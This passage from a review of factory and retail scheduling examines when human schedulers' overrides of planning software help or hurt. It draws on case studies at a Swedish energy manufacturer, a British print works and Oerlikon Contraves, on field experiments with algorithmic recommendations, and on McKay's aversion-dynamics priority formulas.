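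The scheduler has not repaired, overridden or bypassed anything. Wiers and McKay's rough measure is the share of the computer's plan that the scheduler keeps, which is 100% here. The production record will show only that the job started on time.

Even with the correct stock figure, the software would have moved the chair frames to Friday or later, which would at least have been feasible. Thursday was possible only because the table line had a spare drum of glue and its supervisor was willing to lend it. If the table line runs out of glue before the delivery comes, the scheduler has only moved the shortage to another department.

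If the system schedules the promised table legs for late next week, the scheduler will have to override it or break a promise to somebody whose help they may need again. An observer who arrived next week would see an override with no obvious reason for it.

Schedulers also have to get operators to follow the plan. Boasson cites a simulation by Powell and colleagues in which, at certain levels of departure from the plan, people did better by making the best immediate choice than by following an optimised schedule. An invented example shows how this can happen. Under the plan, an operator has to run two jobs in an order that takes 20 extra minutes, because this will save the next machine an hour. The hour is saved only if the next operator also follows the plan. If the chance of that is *q*, the expected gain is 60*q* − 20 minutes, so an operator who thinks *q* is less than one third has good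 reason to ignore the plan.

Boasson suggests this could explain why so many field studies have found schedulers enforcing schedules as well as making them. A scheduler who talks to both operators, and comes back at noon to check on them, makes it more likely that each will do what the other is counting on. The visit will have little effect if the operators don't take the scheduler seriously. MacCarthy notes that a scheduler's perceived status has an important influence on how well such personal networks function.

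## Systems imposed from above at a Swedish manufacturer and a print works

### A thousand orders and four planners

It can be especially hard to get people to follow a plan when senior managers chose the software that produces it. Senior managers at a large Swedish manufacturer in the energy sector introduced an advanced planning and scheduling (APS) system, but people kept pushing orders ahead of its plan, and the company eventually withdrew the software.

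The factory makes and maintains large, heavy components. It is a job shop with many product variants, little automation and a lot of manual work, such as welding. The products' routes through the factory cross, and parts that need rework often go back to an earlier stage. Four planners used an ERP system and Excel spreadsheets to track about a thousand open orders, or 250 each, which one interviewee called "inhuman". In Wiers's typology this looks like a sociotechnical shop, the type least suited to automatic scheduling.

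Three researchers reconstructed the events from 17 interviews with 18 people, two of whom were interviewed together. They held the interviews online between October 2020 and June 2021 and asked about events going back to 2019. They looked for people responsible for digitalising production planning and found others through the first interviewees' recommendations. The interviews are therefore a better guide to how managers and specialists understood events than to what welders did with the plan. Some memories of the early stages may also have changed after the software had failed.

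The company first tried flow boards, physical boards that show where each order is in production. The boards met a lot of resistance. The planning department also objected that they would interfere with the APS software, so the software had at least some support below senior management. Before the boards were properly established, senior managers decided to go ahead with the software instead.

The software was very unstable at first. It updated its plan once a day, although a lot could change on the shop floor in that time. People constantly gave orders priority outside the plan because of their own experience or a pressing deadline. The company then removed the software and tried flow boards again. One interviewee said moving operations along a board by hand was easier and clearer, and gave people a sense of safety. The company was still introducing the boards when the study ended, so it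 is unclear whether they worked better than the software.

### Was the software too slow, or did people refuse to follow it?

Some interviewees blamed the software's instability and its daily updates. Others believed it could have worked if everyone had agreed to follow it. One interviewee had a mixed view, describing the early instability but calling the software very good and regretting only that it did not update live.

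Another interviewee pointed out that the people in a hurry, who did not want to follow the plan, were the ones at the back of the queue. In an invented example, a welding station processes orders A, B, C and D in sequence, and each takes 4 hours, so D finishes at hour 16. If the person responsible for D gets it moved to the front, it finishes 12 hours sooner, at hour 4, and the other three each finish 4 hours later. The total delay is the same, but one person sees a large gain while three others see a small loss that they may put down to bad luck. Moving D may still be right if it is about to miss a delivery and the others have days to spare, but the person asking may know little about the other orders.

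The plan may also have lost support because it was accurate. One interviewee said it was always inconvenient when a system showed how bad things were, and a company was not always ready to accept this. For example, if a plan shows an order finishing three weeks late, somebody has to ring the customer, a call that everyone can put off while the spreadsheet still has the original date.

The researchers emphasized the lack of trust in the software most. They also concluded that employees had a limited understanding of the delays, overwork and rework that result when people depart from a plan. This is plausible in a factory with so many crossing routes, but someone who ignores a plan that is eight hours out of date may fully understand the consequences.

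Slow updates and departures from the plan can also make each other worse. Suppose the software issues its plan at 6:00, and at 9:00 a weld fails inspection. The supervisor sensibly starts another order while the first goes back for rework. By the afternoon the plan is wrong about both orders, and the next supervisor has more reason to ignore it. Research on trust in automation would suggest that a few such visible mistakes could discredit the whole plan.

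A record of when each departure from the plan happened would have helped distinguish between the two explanations. If stale information was the main problem, people would have followed the plan early in the day and departed from it more later on. If people refused to wait their turn, the departures would have started as soon as the plan came out and would mostly have favoured orders near the bottom of the list. Interviews cannot provide such a record. The study also has no delivery figures from before, during and after the software's use.

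Live updates might have caused a different problem by making the schedule harder to follow. *Use of Advanced Planning and Scheduling (APS) systems to support manufacturing planning*, Kjellsdotter Ivert's (2012) doctoral thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, gives more detail on the three companies in *Shop floor characteristics influencing the use of advanced planning and scheduling systems*. The schedule changed from day to day and was difficult to follow when a factory ran the system very often, but it no longer matched reality if the factory did not rerun the system after a disturbance. Data did not need to be as accurate if a factory treated the list of jobs as a guideline. At the energy manufacturer, though, a guideline would have given people in a hurry even more freedom to jump the queue.

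People also resisted the first flow boards, so they were not objecting only to software. Someone can correct a board the moment a weld fails, but the board cannot calculate how the failure affects hundreds of other orders. With a board, the four planners would still have had too much to keep track of.

Even so, going back to a simpler method does not necessarily worsen results. Kjellsdotter Ivert's thesis includes a survey of 326 Swedish manufacturers, about 30% of those contacted, on how they matched their master production schedules to capacity. Firms with a fairly simple method reported better results than firms with hardly any method, but firms using mathematical optimisation reported no further improvement. A well-organised planning process and good data mattered more. The survey relied on the firms' own ratings and covered longer-term planning, so it offers only indirect support for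 flow boards in a job shop.

### How the print workers ordered their jobs

Unlike the Swedish manufacturer, which could withdraw its software when people would not follow it, a British printing company was bound by contract to use its system. Bowers, Button and Sharrock studied the company, which they call Establishment Printers, in *Workflow From Within and Without* (1995). It employed more than 2,000 people and had taken over the print rooms at three sites of a government department, two in the north of England and one in London. To win the work, it had to commit to a system that would record shop-floor activity as it happened. Reports from the system went to monthly audit meetings, where the department checked that it was getting the service it had paid for.

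The researchers call the system PF2. It was workflow software, which organises or records the steps of a job, and it did not calculate a schedule. The case complements the Swedish one by showing how much trouble a system can cause through what people have to record, even if it does not tell them which job to run next.

Staff in the front office took in each order and attached a copy to the job as a docket. They then put the job in a suitable operator's in-tray, normally with the earliest delivery date on top. Operators seldom worked straight down the pile. They looked through the dockets to see how long each job would take and what other processes it needed, and rearranged the jobs to keep people and machines evenly busy.

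They had a particularly good reason to do this on the digital printing machines, which could copy one job while the operator scanned in another. In an invented example, an in-tray holds three small jobs and one long one. Each small job needs 15 minutes of scanning and 5 minutes of copying. The long job is already in the machine's memory and needs 60 minutes of copying.

| Order of work | Scanning ends | Copying of the long job | All four jobs finished |
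|---|---|---|---|
| Small jobs first | Minute 45 | Minutes 50 to 110 | Minute 110 |
| Long job first | Minute 45 | Minutes 0 to 60 | Minute 75 |

Starting with the long job saves 35 minutes, because the operator does all the scanning while it runs. The small jobs finish later, which is fine if nobody needs them yet. Operators also liked to start a long job just before lunch, so that a colleague coming back from a break could finish it.

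Operators sometimes started work before the order was official, which the researchers call jumping the gun. If the cover of a monthly report never changed, they could print it before the contents arrived. Customers also telephoned for more copies of documents that the printer had stored. *Disempowerment and Resistance in the Print Industry?*, a later account of the same company by Button, Mason and Sharrock, describes how operators visited the office to see which of these requests had come in and printed some of the copies before the paperwork was ready. The office staff knew and cooperated.

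The operators also helped each other. They could hear from a change in a machine's pitch that its paper was about to run out, and would refill it for a colleague who was elsewhere. At one of the northern sites, a woman called Mary ran the counter for small, same-day jobs, which was sometimes busy and sometimes quiet. An operator with too much work could look up at Mary through the large window between the counter and the shop floor, get a nod, and pass her a job.

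None of this needed a scheduling program. Button and Sharrock (2002), in *Operating the production calculus*, report little take-up of software designed to automate scheduling in the printing industry, and suggest that the way staff schedule jobs together may help explain this.

### What the operators had to record

PF2 had keypads around the shop floor. An operator starting a process had to enter who they were, the job number and the process. At the end they identified themselves and the job again, and entered the materials used and any waste. The system modelled a job as a series of processes, each done by a single operator who worked on only one process at a time.

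This model did not fit the way people worked. A job started early had no number yet, so operators had nothing to enter. An operator who had logged the start of a long copying run could not log the scanning done during it. Scanning takes a lot of labour, and the company wanted to bill the department for it separately, but this work was missing from the record.

Shared work also caused problems. If one person loaded paper, another unloaded copies and a third scanned the next pages, they had to agree which of them had officially done the job, and the other two might appear idle. Someone who took over a machine at lunchtime had to log the work under the first operator's name, so the record didn't show the first operator's lunch break.

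Button and colleagues add that operators became formally accountable for any waste or paper jams logged under their numbers. This made them more hesitant to help each other and put the practice of passing work to Mary in doubt.

Recording jobs also took time. A job with unusual materials and some waste could take several minutes to enter, and a job of 20,000 copies took about as long to record as a job of two. An operator who spent two minutes recording each of 30 small jobs in a day would spend an hour pressing keys. At the counter, customers had to wait while staff recorded jobs.

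### Keeping the presses running and the records acceptable

The London site kept using PF2 during the working day and looked for ways around its limits. One was a "gang job", in which operators entered the materials for several jobs as a single total and the system divided it equally among them. If a 2-copy job and a 200-copy job went through together, each would appear in the records as 101 copies, and the first customer could be charged for 99 copies that belonged to the second. Staff could therefore use gang jobs only when several very similar jobs arrived together.

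They also used an entry called a "labour charge" to record a second piece of work while the first was still running. The operator could make this entry only after finishing the work, and had to note separately when it had started. Under London's compromise, the staff had worked overtime every week since the contract began. In six months they had cleared their in-trays during the working day only once, after PF2 had been out of action for three days.

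This last detail suggests that the system was slowing the work down, but one occasion is not much evidence. Orders may have been unusually light that week, and some of the overtime could have come from a new contract. Bowers and colleagues do not give overtime figures for the northern sites for comparison.

The northern sites tried PF2's workarounds and then gave up using the keypads. Office staff still entered new jobs in the system at the start of the day, but the operators wrote what they did on the paper dockets. At the end of the day or the next morning, one office worker typed the operators, materials and other details into the system. The operators could again start jobs early, work on two things at once and help each other.

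Button and colleagues argue that the operators were objecting to a poorly designed method of recording their work, not resisting surveillance. The operators wrote down much the same information that the system would have collected, and shop-floor managers, most of whom had been operators themselves, helped to devise the arrangement. The operators also liked other new technology, including the digital presses.

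The argument is convincing about the staff's motives, because they acted openly and their own managers took part. It is less reassuring for the customer. The department wanted a system that captured the data automatically, partly because it did not regard operators' own records as objective, but it received those records in the format of an automatic system. Button and colleagues write that the staff were not trying to deceive the department, and that it seemed satisfied with the service. But they do not report whether the department knew how the company was producing the records, so its satisfaction is weak evidence that it would have accepted them.

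### Difficulties that recur

The Swedish and British cases involve very different software, so a difficulty that appears in both probably does not come from one bad product. Kjellsdotter Ivert and Jonsson (2011) provide a further comparison in *Problems in the onward and upward phase of APS system implementation*. They interviewed project members and users at three manufacturers that had used APS systems for planning over longer periods: a chemical company, a maker of soft cheese and other dairy products, and a brewery. They found six problems and sorted them into three groups.

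- With the planning process, the companies had trouble moving forward, depended on consultants, and spent too much time in the system.
- With the system itself, they ran other tools such as Excel alongside it, and left much of its potential unused.
- With the plan, the problem was that it contained errors or that people did not consider it feasible.

The clearest link between the cases is that people ran a second system. The Swedish energy company kept its spreadsheets throughout, and the northern print sites went back to paper dockets. At the three manufacturers, people did this partly because the APS software did not produce the reports they needed, so a second system is not always a sign that people distrust the main one. Banning Excel in these circumstances would remove the reports without making anyone trust the plan more.

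The time people spent on the system was also a problem at the print works and the three manufacturers. The accounts of the energy company and the print works do not mention dependence on consultants, however. Kjellsdotter Ivert and Jonsson chose companies that had experienced problems, so their findings show what can go wrong with APS systems but not how often.

Kjellsdotter Ivert and Jonsson traced the problems partly to technical faults, but more to people's understanding of the software and to how the company organised the project. Some users did not know what the software could do or how to interpret its results. They also propose that problems are less likely when senior managers give the project priority. Senior managers at the Swedish energy company had decided to install a system, but this did not ensure that people had time to make it work. One interviewee there said that they had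 no time for improvements that might be very valuable to customers.

Kjellsdotter Ivert also compared two installations at the chemical company. In 2001, an APS system produced a forecast and turned it into a delivery plan and then a production plan, with little or no human involvement. It often made incorrect suggestions, and users could not trace where the figures came from. With a different system in 2007, staff contributed what they knew while the plans were being developed. The plans became more accurate, people trusted them more, and more of the organisation used them.

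She attributes the better result mainly to how the company used the second system. This reading is reasonable, and it suggests that the energy company might have done better by letting people correct the plan inside the software before they began to work around it. But the company had also changed its software and had six more years of experience, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from involving the staff.

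### What management gained and what the shop floor gained

The people who choose a planning system often benefit from it differently from those who have to supply its data or follow its plan.

| System | Gains for management or planners | Effects on the shop floor |
|---|---|---|
| APS at the Swedish energy company | A clearer, sometimes unwelcome picture of late orders, until the company withdrew the software | A daily plan that was soon out of date, and less freedom to rush an order if people obeyed it |
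| PF2 at the London print site | Reports for the contract, with some errors from shared entries | More recording and weekly overtime |
| PF2 at the northern print sites | Reports for the contract, but no live view of the work | Their old methods back, with extra typing for one member of the office staff |
| APS at Kjellsdotter Ivert's three shop-floor scheduling sites | Better support for decisions and simpler administration | At one factory, complaints about strange priorities and wrong operation times |

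At that last factory, some operators used their own priority rules instead of the schedule. The planners and operators may both have described the system accurately. If a program cuts the time needed to make a schedule from three hours to one, the planner saves two hours even if the schedule is no better. The operators don't save that time, but they are the first to find out that a 40-minute job has been scheduled for 20.

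The energy company's managers had hoped to see deliveries more clearly and to hold less stock. The interviews suggest that they could see deliveries somewhat better, but there are no figures on stocks. On the shop floor, the clearest reported gain came from the boards, which helped people see where their work fitted into the whole.

Besides reports for the customer, management at the print works had expected PF2 to keep track of stock, show managers what was happening at all three sites, and perhaps replace clocking on and off. The northern sites gave up many of these other benefits when they stopped entering data during the day. Their shop-floor managers may not have missed the information on individual operators, since Button and colleagues found that they already knew it from working alongside the operators.

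The company did gain the contract. The operators had an interest in this too, since their jobs depended on the company keeping its customers. Bowers and colleagues accept that a system like PF2 could even be a reasonable solution if, among other things, the company includes the extra recording work as a cost in its bids.

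## Whether the schedulers' changes improved results

Going back to paper dockets seems to have made the print workers' days easier, but it is harder to say whether customers got their jobs any sooner. Most field studies of factory schedulers similarly describe in detail how people changed the software's plan, but give few figures on the effects of those changes.

### Why factory records rarely give an answer

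Once a scheduler has replaced the software's plan, nobody can observe what that plan would have achieved. An analyst could simulate it against the day's actual breakdowns and absences, but would have to guess how the shop floor would have reacted. The plan will look worse than it was if the simulated operators stand idle whenever a job is stuck, and better than it was if they always switch to the best available job, because part of the credit will then belong to human scheduling that the analyst has built into the simulation.

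The objective can also change during the week. Suppose a scheduler spends Monday and Tuesday keeping total lateness low, and on Wednesday the sales director insists that one customer's order leave on Friday, whatever the consequences. The scheduler pushes that order through and five others finish late. Wednesday's changes increased total lateness, though the scheduler did what the firm wanted. But a scheduler who can state the objective afterwards can justify almost any result, so a researcher would have to record the objective before seeing the outcome.

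Schedulers affect the results as well as the plan. A scheduler who has moved a job forward will probably ring the storeman to check that its castings are there, and may not do the same for a job that the software put first. If the scheduler's plan works better, the phone call may be the reason. The scheduler may also have set the lead times and priorities that the software used, in which case a bad plan from the software is partly the scheduler's own work.

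### The comparison that would measure an override

The value of an override is the difference between the result of the scheduler's choice and the result the software's choice would have had in the same situation. Comparing overridden decisions with accepted ones does not measure this, because schedulers choose which decisions to override. This selection problem is worst when they override only the difficult cases.

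In an invented example, a scheduler goes through 100 recommendations, accepts the 80 routine ones and overrides the 20 difficult ones.

| Decisions | Average lateness with the software's choice | Average lateness with the scheduler's choice | Average lateness in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 routine | 1 hour | 1 hour (the same choice) | 1 hour |
| 20 difficult | 10 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours |

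Overriding the software makes jobs 4 hours less late on average, even though the records show that overridden jobs were 6 hours late on average and accepted jobs only 1 hour late. Without the changes, the overridden jobs would have been 10 hours late on average. Comparing overridden jobs with accepted ones can also make the schedulers' changes look better than they are, if schedulers have time to override only on quiet days, when most jobs finish on time anyway.

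An experiment can avoid this by letting the scheduler propose overrides and then carrying out a random half of them. The blocked proposals would average 10 hours of lateness and the others 6. The difference of 4 hours is the true effect of each override, equal to 0.8 hours when averaged over all 100 decisions. The experiment would not show what would happen if the scheduler also changed the 80 routine decisions. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two experiments on retail prices that varied whether a manager's proposed change took effect. The first covered 32,000 products in 12 countries.

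### A Swiss factory where rescheduling fed on itself

At Oerlikon Contraves, a Swiss defence supplier, people's changes seem to have made the plan less stable. Philip Moscoso, Jan Fransoo and Dieter Fischer interviewed the company's planners and managers, and IESE Business School's *Don't let "planning bullwhip" sting your performance* (2010) summarises their findings.

Until 2002 the company used an ERP system to work out which parts to make, which materials to buy, and by what date. Four groups then worked on the plan. Dispatchers set rough start and end dates for each customer's order. A work preparation unit adjusted these dates for the different parts of the shop floor, and the production units made last-minute changes. Order chasers followed up on orders that were at risk of being late.

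With the chasers' help, the company met 87% of its due dates. But the chasers did this by pushing high-priority orders through the shop floor while regular orders repeatedly waited, and a large backlog built up.

The 87% on-time figure would be the same whether the other 13% of orders were a day late or a year late. Finishing an order that is already late does not raise the figure, so a chaser trying to raise it would neglect that order and work on one that could still meet its date. The chasers may well have improved the figure that people watched while making late orders even later.

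Moscoso and colleagues call the resulting instability "planning bullwhip", after the bullwhip effect in supply chains, where small changes in customers' demand become large swings in orders to suppliers. The loop ran roughly like this:

1. Orders ran late, partly because the company did not update the ERP system often enough for it to match the shop floor.
2. Chasers and production units moved urgent orders forward, mostly by informal agreement.
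3. The orders they displaced waited longer, and some of those became urgent too.
4. Planners saw the backlog grow, rescheduled open orders and updated the lead times.
5. The new dates had to pass through several levels of planning, and people at each level made further changes. The plan and the shop floor drifted further apart, and more orders ran late.

Updating lead times to match what is happening in the factory can make orders take longer, according to an argument that *Dynamic Planned Lead Times in Production Planning and Control Systems* (Thürer, Fernandes and colleagues, 2022) traces back to 1970. If planners respond to late orders by allowing more time for each one, the factory starts orders earlier, more work waits on the shop floor, and every order takes longer.

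Suppose a factory finishes 10 orders a week and 10 orders fall due each week. The planned lead time is two weeks, so there are 20 orders on the shop floor, and each takes 20 ÷ 10 = 2 weeks. A breakdown then reduces output by half a week's worth. Five orders that should have left are still there, so orders now take 2.5 weeks. The planners raise the lead time to three weeks, so they release an extra week's worth of orders at once.

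| | Planned lead time | Orders on the shop floor | Time each order takes | Lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the breakdown | 2 weeks | 20 | 2 weeks | None |
| After the breakdown | 2 weeks | 25 | 2.5 weeks | Half a week |
| After one increase | 3 weeks | 35 | 3.5 weeks | Half a week |
| After a second increase | 4 weeks | 45 | 4.5 weeks | Half a week |

The increases achieve nothing, because each extra week fills up with another week's work. Enough overtime to finish five orders would have solved the problem at any stage.

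Models give some support to this account. Selçuk, Fransoo and de Kok (2006), in *The effect of updating lead times on the performance of hierarchical planning*, simulated a job shop that makes components for a line of final products. Under certain conditions, frequent updates led to erratic and very long lead times. *An explicit analysis of the lead time syndrome* (2009) reports a similar result from a mathematical model of a single product. The updates leave average capacity use unchanged, but more work waits and orders take longer.

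However, Thürer and colleagues argue that the loop matters much less in a factory that makes only what customers have already ordered, because planners there soon run out of orders to release early. In their simulation of such a factory, with six stations, the harm came from shortening lead times in slack periods, which left more work for the next busy period. If Oerlikon Contraves built mostly to order, the chasers' priorities probably did more damage than the lead times.

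In 2003 the company gave all planning decisions to a control centre with ten experienced planners. It did away with the order chasers and required the production units to follow the centre's plans strictly. It also installed an APS system to support the planners, who still made the decisions. Closer links with the shop floor kept the planners up to date on production, and they could tell the units what would change after a breakdown or a late delivery.

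The backlog fell from 30,000 working hours to 2,500 in just over two months. Moscoso and colleagues report that the company then met 97% of its due dates.

The backlog fell surprisingly fast. Working off 27,500 hours in nine weeks would take about 76 people full time, in addition to the work on new orders. Some of the backlog may have disappeared because planners gave orders realistic dates or withdrew work that the factory had started too early. That would still be better planning, but the factory would have done less than 27,500 hours of extra work.

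The company also changed its organisation, software and rules at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. The case is good evidence that many people changing a plan separately can make matters worse. It is not evidence against human scheduling in general, because the remedy gave ten planners firmer control of the plan than anyone had before. They could also keep the plan current, unlike the software that the Swedish energy company withdrew.

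### Stores, warehouses and vending machines

Researchers have measured the effects of people's changes to software recommendations more precisely in retail and logistics than in factories. Firms in those industries make thousands of similar decisions and can treat some of them differently to compare the results.

In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010) studied a supermarket chain where a computer system advised store managers what to order. They analysed orders, shipments and sales for 19,417 item-store combinations from five stores. The managers consistently moved orders from peak days to quieter ones. For example, if the system advised ordering ten cases of soup for a Saturday, a manager might order them for Wednesday, when the staff had time to fill the shelves.

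The results suggest that managers improved on the system by accounting for two things it ignored: the cost of handling goods in the store and the extra sales from having more on the shelf. Many of their changes would have looked like mistakes if the chain had judged them only by how long goods stayed in stock. The evidence is weaker than that from an experiment because it comes from patterns in past orders. The researchers also built a method that learned from the managers' changes. It did better than the managers, spreading the handling work more evenly with about the same stock.

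The best test of overrides themselves is an experiment at an American car parts retailer, which Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) report in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*. The retailer had a tool that forecast demand for each part in each store and recommended removing poor sellers. Its buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the researchers had the company follow the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignore them in a random selection of others. The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products.

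The buyers' wishes were recorded for both groups of stores, which largely removes the selection problem. Profitability was 5.77% lower where the company followed the overrides. But the overrides raised profitability by more than 23% for products new to the market. The tool had little sales history for these parts, while the buyers could ask their contacts at the manufacturers what car dealers were ordering. The overall result was negative because most of the parts were mature or in decline.

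The average therefore depends heavily on the mix of products. Suppose, for illustration, that new products accounted for 5% of the profit at stake. The overrides must then have reduced profit on all other products by about 7.3% to give an average loss of 5.77%. If both effects stayed the same, a retailer with about a quarter of its profit in new products would have broken even on the overrides, and one with a larger share would have gained from them.

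Warehouse packers at Alibaba in China had less to gain from inside knowledge than factory schedulers did. An algorithm told them which items to put in which box, and in what order. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, typically by taking a larger box, and that doing so increased packing time. They distinguish cases where workers knew a better solution from cases where they could not, or would not, follow the instructions exactly. For example, a program may correctly calculate that a kettle, a lamp and six mugs fit in a small box, but the packer may need several attempts to fit them in.

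Sun and colleagues then tested a new algorithm that predicted which packages workers would move to a larger box and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. They randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one. Among the targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

The experiment measured the value of anticipating workers' changes, not the value of the changes themselves. If the whole saving came from the 5.7% of packages where workers no longer switched boxes, each avoided switch would have saved nearly 80% of an average packing time. That is possible if workers would otherwise have had to unpack a full box and start again. But some of the saving may have come from packages that workers would otherwise have squeezed slowly into the small box.

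A firm can also limit overrides without banning them. *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 553 workers at a Chinese vending machine company, where an AI system decided how much stock each machine should get. Some workers could not change its decisions, some could change them freely, and some could reduce the quantities of at most two products per machine. Unlimited overrides cut stock by 1.95% but cut sales by 1.19%. With the limit, stock fell by 1.28% and sales did not fall.

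The workers with a limit on overrides chose better products to override. This suggests people may have some idea which of their changes are most valuable, even when they make too many. The gains were largest for experienced workers and for certain products, including those whose sales were still growing, which fits the car parts result.

Assigning cases to analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency is closer to scheduling than the work in the studies above, none of which involved scheduling. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly gave analysts lists of cases drawn up either by their managers or by an algorithm. Compared with the managers' lists, the algorithm's lists reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. In a separate part of the experiment, suggesting a completion date raised that share by about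 4 points. The managers made their own lists instead of correcting the algorithm's, so the experiment compares two ways of assigning work and does not measure the effect of overriding the algorithm.

### How much of this applies to factories

The factory studies do not establish whether schedulers' overrides improved results on average, let alone by how much. They support only narrower claims. Schedulers sometimes know facts that make the software's plan impossible, and then someone has to change it. Uncoordinated changes can add to a backlog, as they seem to have done at Oerlikon Contraves, and some actions in the truck factory Wiers studied helped at first but did harm later.

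Schedulers, like the car parts buyers, probably do best where they know something the system does not. A machine that has just come back from repair is in some ways like a product with no sales history. But this is an extrapolation, and the retail percentages don't show how large the effect would be for schedulers. The buyers could only keep a part or let it go. A scheduler can borrow a crew from another department or persuade a customer to accept a later date, which gives more opportunities both to improve on the software and to cause trouble elsewhere.

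Blocking a random half of a scheduler's changes would be awkward in a factory. If the software has assigned work to a machine with no operator, the experimenter can't make the work go ahead. Changes also affect each other. A scheduler may move one job forward only because another is moving back, and allowing one move without the other produces a schedule that matches neither the scheduler's version nor the software's.

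Running whole weeks on one plan or the other would avoid this second problem, but it would take a long time. Suppose on-time delivery varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and the scheduler's changes raise it by 3 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that at the usual 5% significance level, the factory would need about 112 weeks with the changes and 112 without, or more than four years in total. Its machines and scheduler might change during that time.

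A factory with many similar machines could get an answer sooner by randomly choosing each week which machines follow the software's plan. Results for a single machine would vary more. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the experiment would need about 1,400 machine-weeks. A moulding plant with 70 machines, like Birkbys, could provide that in 20 weeks. But this would work only if jobs stayed on their machines, and moving jobs to another machine is one of the main things a scheduler does when something breaks down.

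## Software built around schedulers' knowledge

If schedulers do best where they know something the software does not, one remedy is to give the software that knowledge. McKay investigated how far this could go in his 1992 thesis, which examined the unstated assumptions behind mathematical scheduling and analysed the information a scheduler needs to make a workable schedule when those assumptions fail.

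### The 30% that was hard to computerise

According to Wiers and McKay, a large part of this enriched data could in principle go into a program. McKay judged that about 30% could not easily or could not legally be included.

The 30% is a share of the data, and it may affect a larger share of decisions. If a decision needs three facts, and each independently has a 70% chance of being one that a program could hold, the program will have all three only 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If the facts it can't hold cluster in a few decisions, it will do better than this on the rest. The 30% is also one researcher's judgement of one case, made with the computers of the early 1990s in mind.

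Two of the examples are about people. In one, a crew's attitude during training determined where one job went on one shift. Wiers and McKay accept that an analyst could say afterwards that this was programmable, but it is hard to know beforehand that it will matter. A factory with 12 crews working 250 days a year would need 3,000 attitude ratings a year to be sure of having the one the scheduler used.

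In the other example, a worker had an alcohol problem and the scheduler wanted to keep that person away from critical jobs. Programming this would take only one field and one rule, but Wiers and McKay warn that storing the information could lead to personnel disputes and lawsuits. A firm could store the restriction without the reason, but then nobody could explain why the worker was barred from those jobs.

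The scheduler's private rule has a similar fault. The scheduler may be wrong about the worker, or may have been right last year but not now, and nobody can check a rule that exists only in someone's head. The legal risk explains why the fact is not in the software, but it doesn't show that the scheduler should use it.

### Why the software lacks a fact

A firm that wants to reduce the 30% needs to know why each fact is missing, because the remedies differ.

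| Why the software lacks the fact | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded it | A fitter repaired a machine overnight | A maintenance record that the scheduling program can read |
| It matters too briefly to justify a place in the model | The crew's attitude during training | A quick way to enter a one-off instruction |
| Storing it would be unlawful or improper | The worker's alcohol problem | Action by management, since better software would not help |
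| It does not exist until people negotiate it | A customer agrees to take half an order tomorrow | A quick way to change the order once the customer has agreed |

Technology has made some of this information easier to collect. In 2006 Wiers and McKay listed the weather at a border crossing among the things a scheduling system could not practically include, but a program can now look that up in a second. They also listed a worker's health after an evening of partying, which is still hard to collect and which most workers would probably not want collected.

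Software cannot collect negotiated facts in advance, however, because they don't exist until the scheduler and the customer agree on them. Until the scheduler rings the customer, the correct entry in the database is the full order, due today. Whether the customer agrees to a delay may depend on who is asking and how the last favour turned out. A program could still help the scheduler choose which customer to ring by quickly calculating which delay would free the most machine time.

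### A scheduler's habit as a formula

Researchers have turned some of this knowledge into algorithms. In *‘Aversion dynamics’ scheduling when the system changes* (2000), McKay, Thomas Morton and two colleagues started from the observation that schedulers avoid running rare and expensive jobs just after maintenance or a repair. The first version of aversion dynamics, Averse-1, extends an existing rule for choosing a machine's next job.

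The existing rule, known as R&M after Rachamadugu and Morton, gives each waiting job a priority and picks the highest:

priority = (*w* / *p*) × exp(−*S* / (*k* × *m*))

*w* is the job's importance, *p* is its processing time and *m* is the average processing time. *S* is the slack, the time left before the job must start to finish on time, and *k* is a number that users tune. The exponential part equals 1 when there is no slack and shrinks as the slack grows, so short, important, urgent jobs go first.

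Averse-1 multiplies this priority by a second factor, which McKay and Black give as:

1 / (1 + *β* × *α* × *x* / (*p* + *x*)), where *x* = *p* × *τ* × exp(−*α* × *h*)

Here *x* is the extra time the job would take because of the disturbance. It depends on the job's sensitivity, *τ*, and on *h*, the time since the disturbance. It fades at the rate *α*, much as a hot object cools, and *β* is another tuning number. When *x* is almost zero, the second factor is almost 1 and the ordinary rule applies again almost unchanged.

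In an invented example, two 4-hour jobs are waiting and neither has any slack. Job X has an importance of 6 and a sensitivity of 1, so it would take twice as long immediately after a repair. Job Y has an importance of 5 and a sensitivity of 0. R&M always ranks X first, because 6/4 = 1.5 is more than 5/4 = 1.25. With *α* = 0.5 per hour and *β* = 2, Averse-1 ranks Y first for a while after a repair.

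| Hours since the repair | Extra time X would need | Priority of X | Priority of Y | Next job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 hours | 1.00 | 1.25 | Y |
| 1 | 2.4 hours | 1.09 | 1.25 | Y |
| 2 | 1.5 hours | 1.18 | 1.25 | Y |
| 3 | 0.9 hours | 1.27 | 1.25 | X |
| 4 | 0.5 hours | 1.34 | 1.25 | X |

The switch comes about 2 hours and 46 minutes after the repair. A computer can calculate this easily, but someone has to supply each job's sensitivity and the rate at which each machine settles down. Manufacturing databases do not normally hold those numbers, so the formula still depends on what the scheduler knows.

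### How the formulas performed

The researchers tested Averse-1 in simulations of a single machine. They measured total weighted lateness, the sum of each job's lateness multiplied by its importance. Averse-1 averaged 7.8% better than R&M across 81 combinations of conditions when the disturbance had the expected effect, and 0.7% worse across 27 combinations when it had no effect. On those averages, the precaution is worthwhile if the chance of the disturbance having the expected effect is above roughly 0.7 / (0.7 + 7.8), or 8%.

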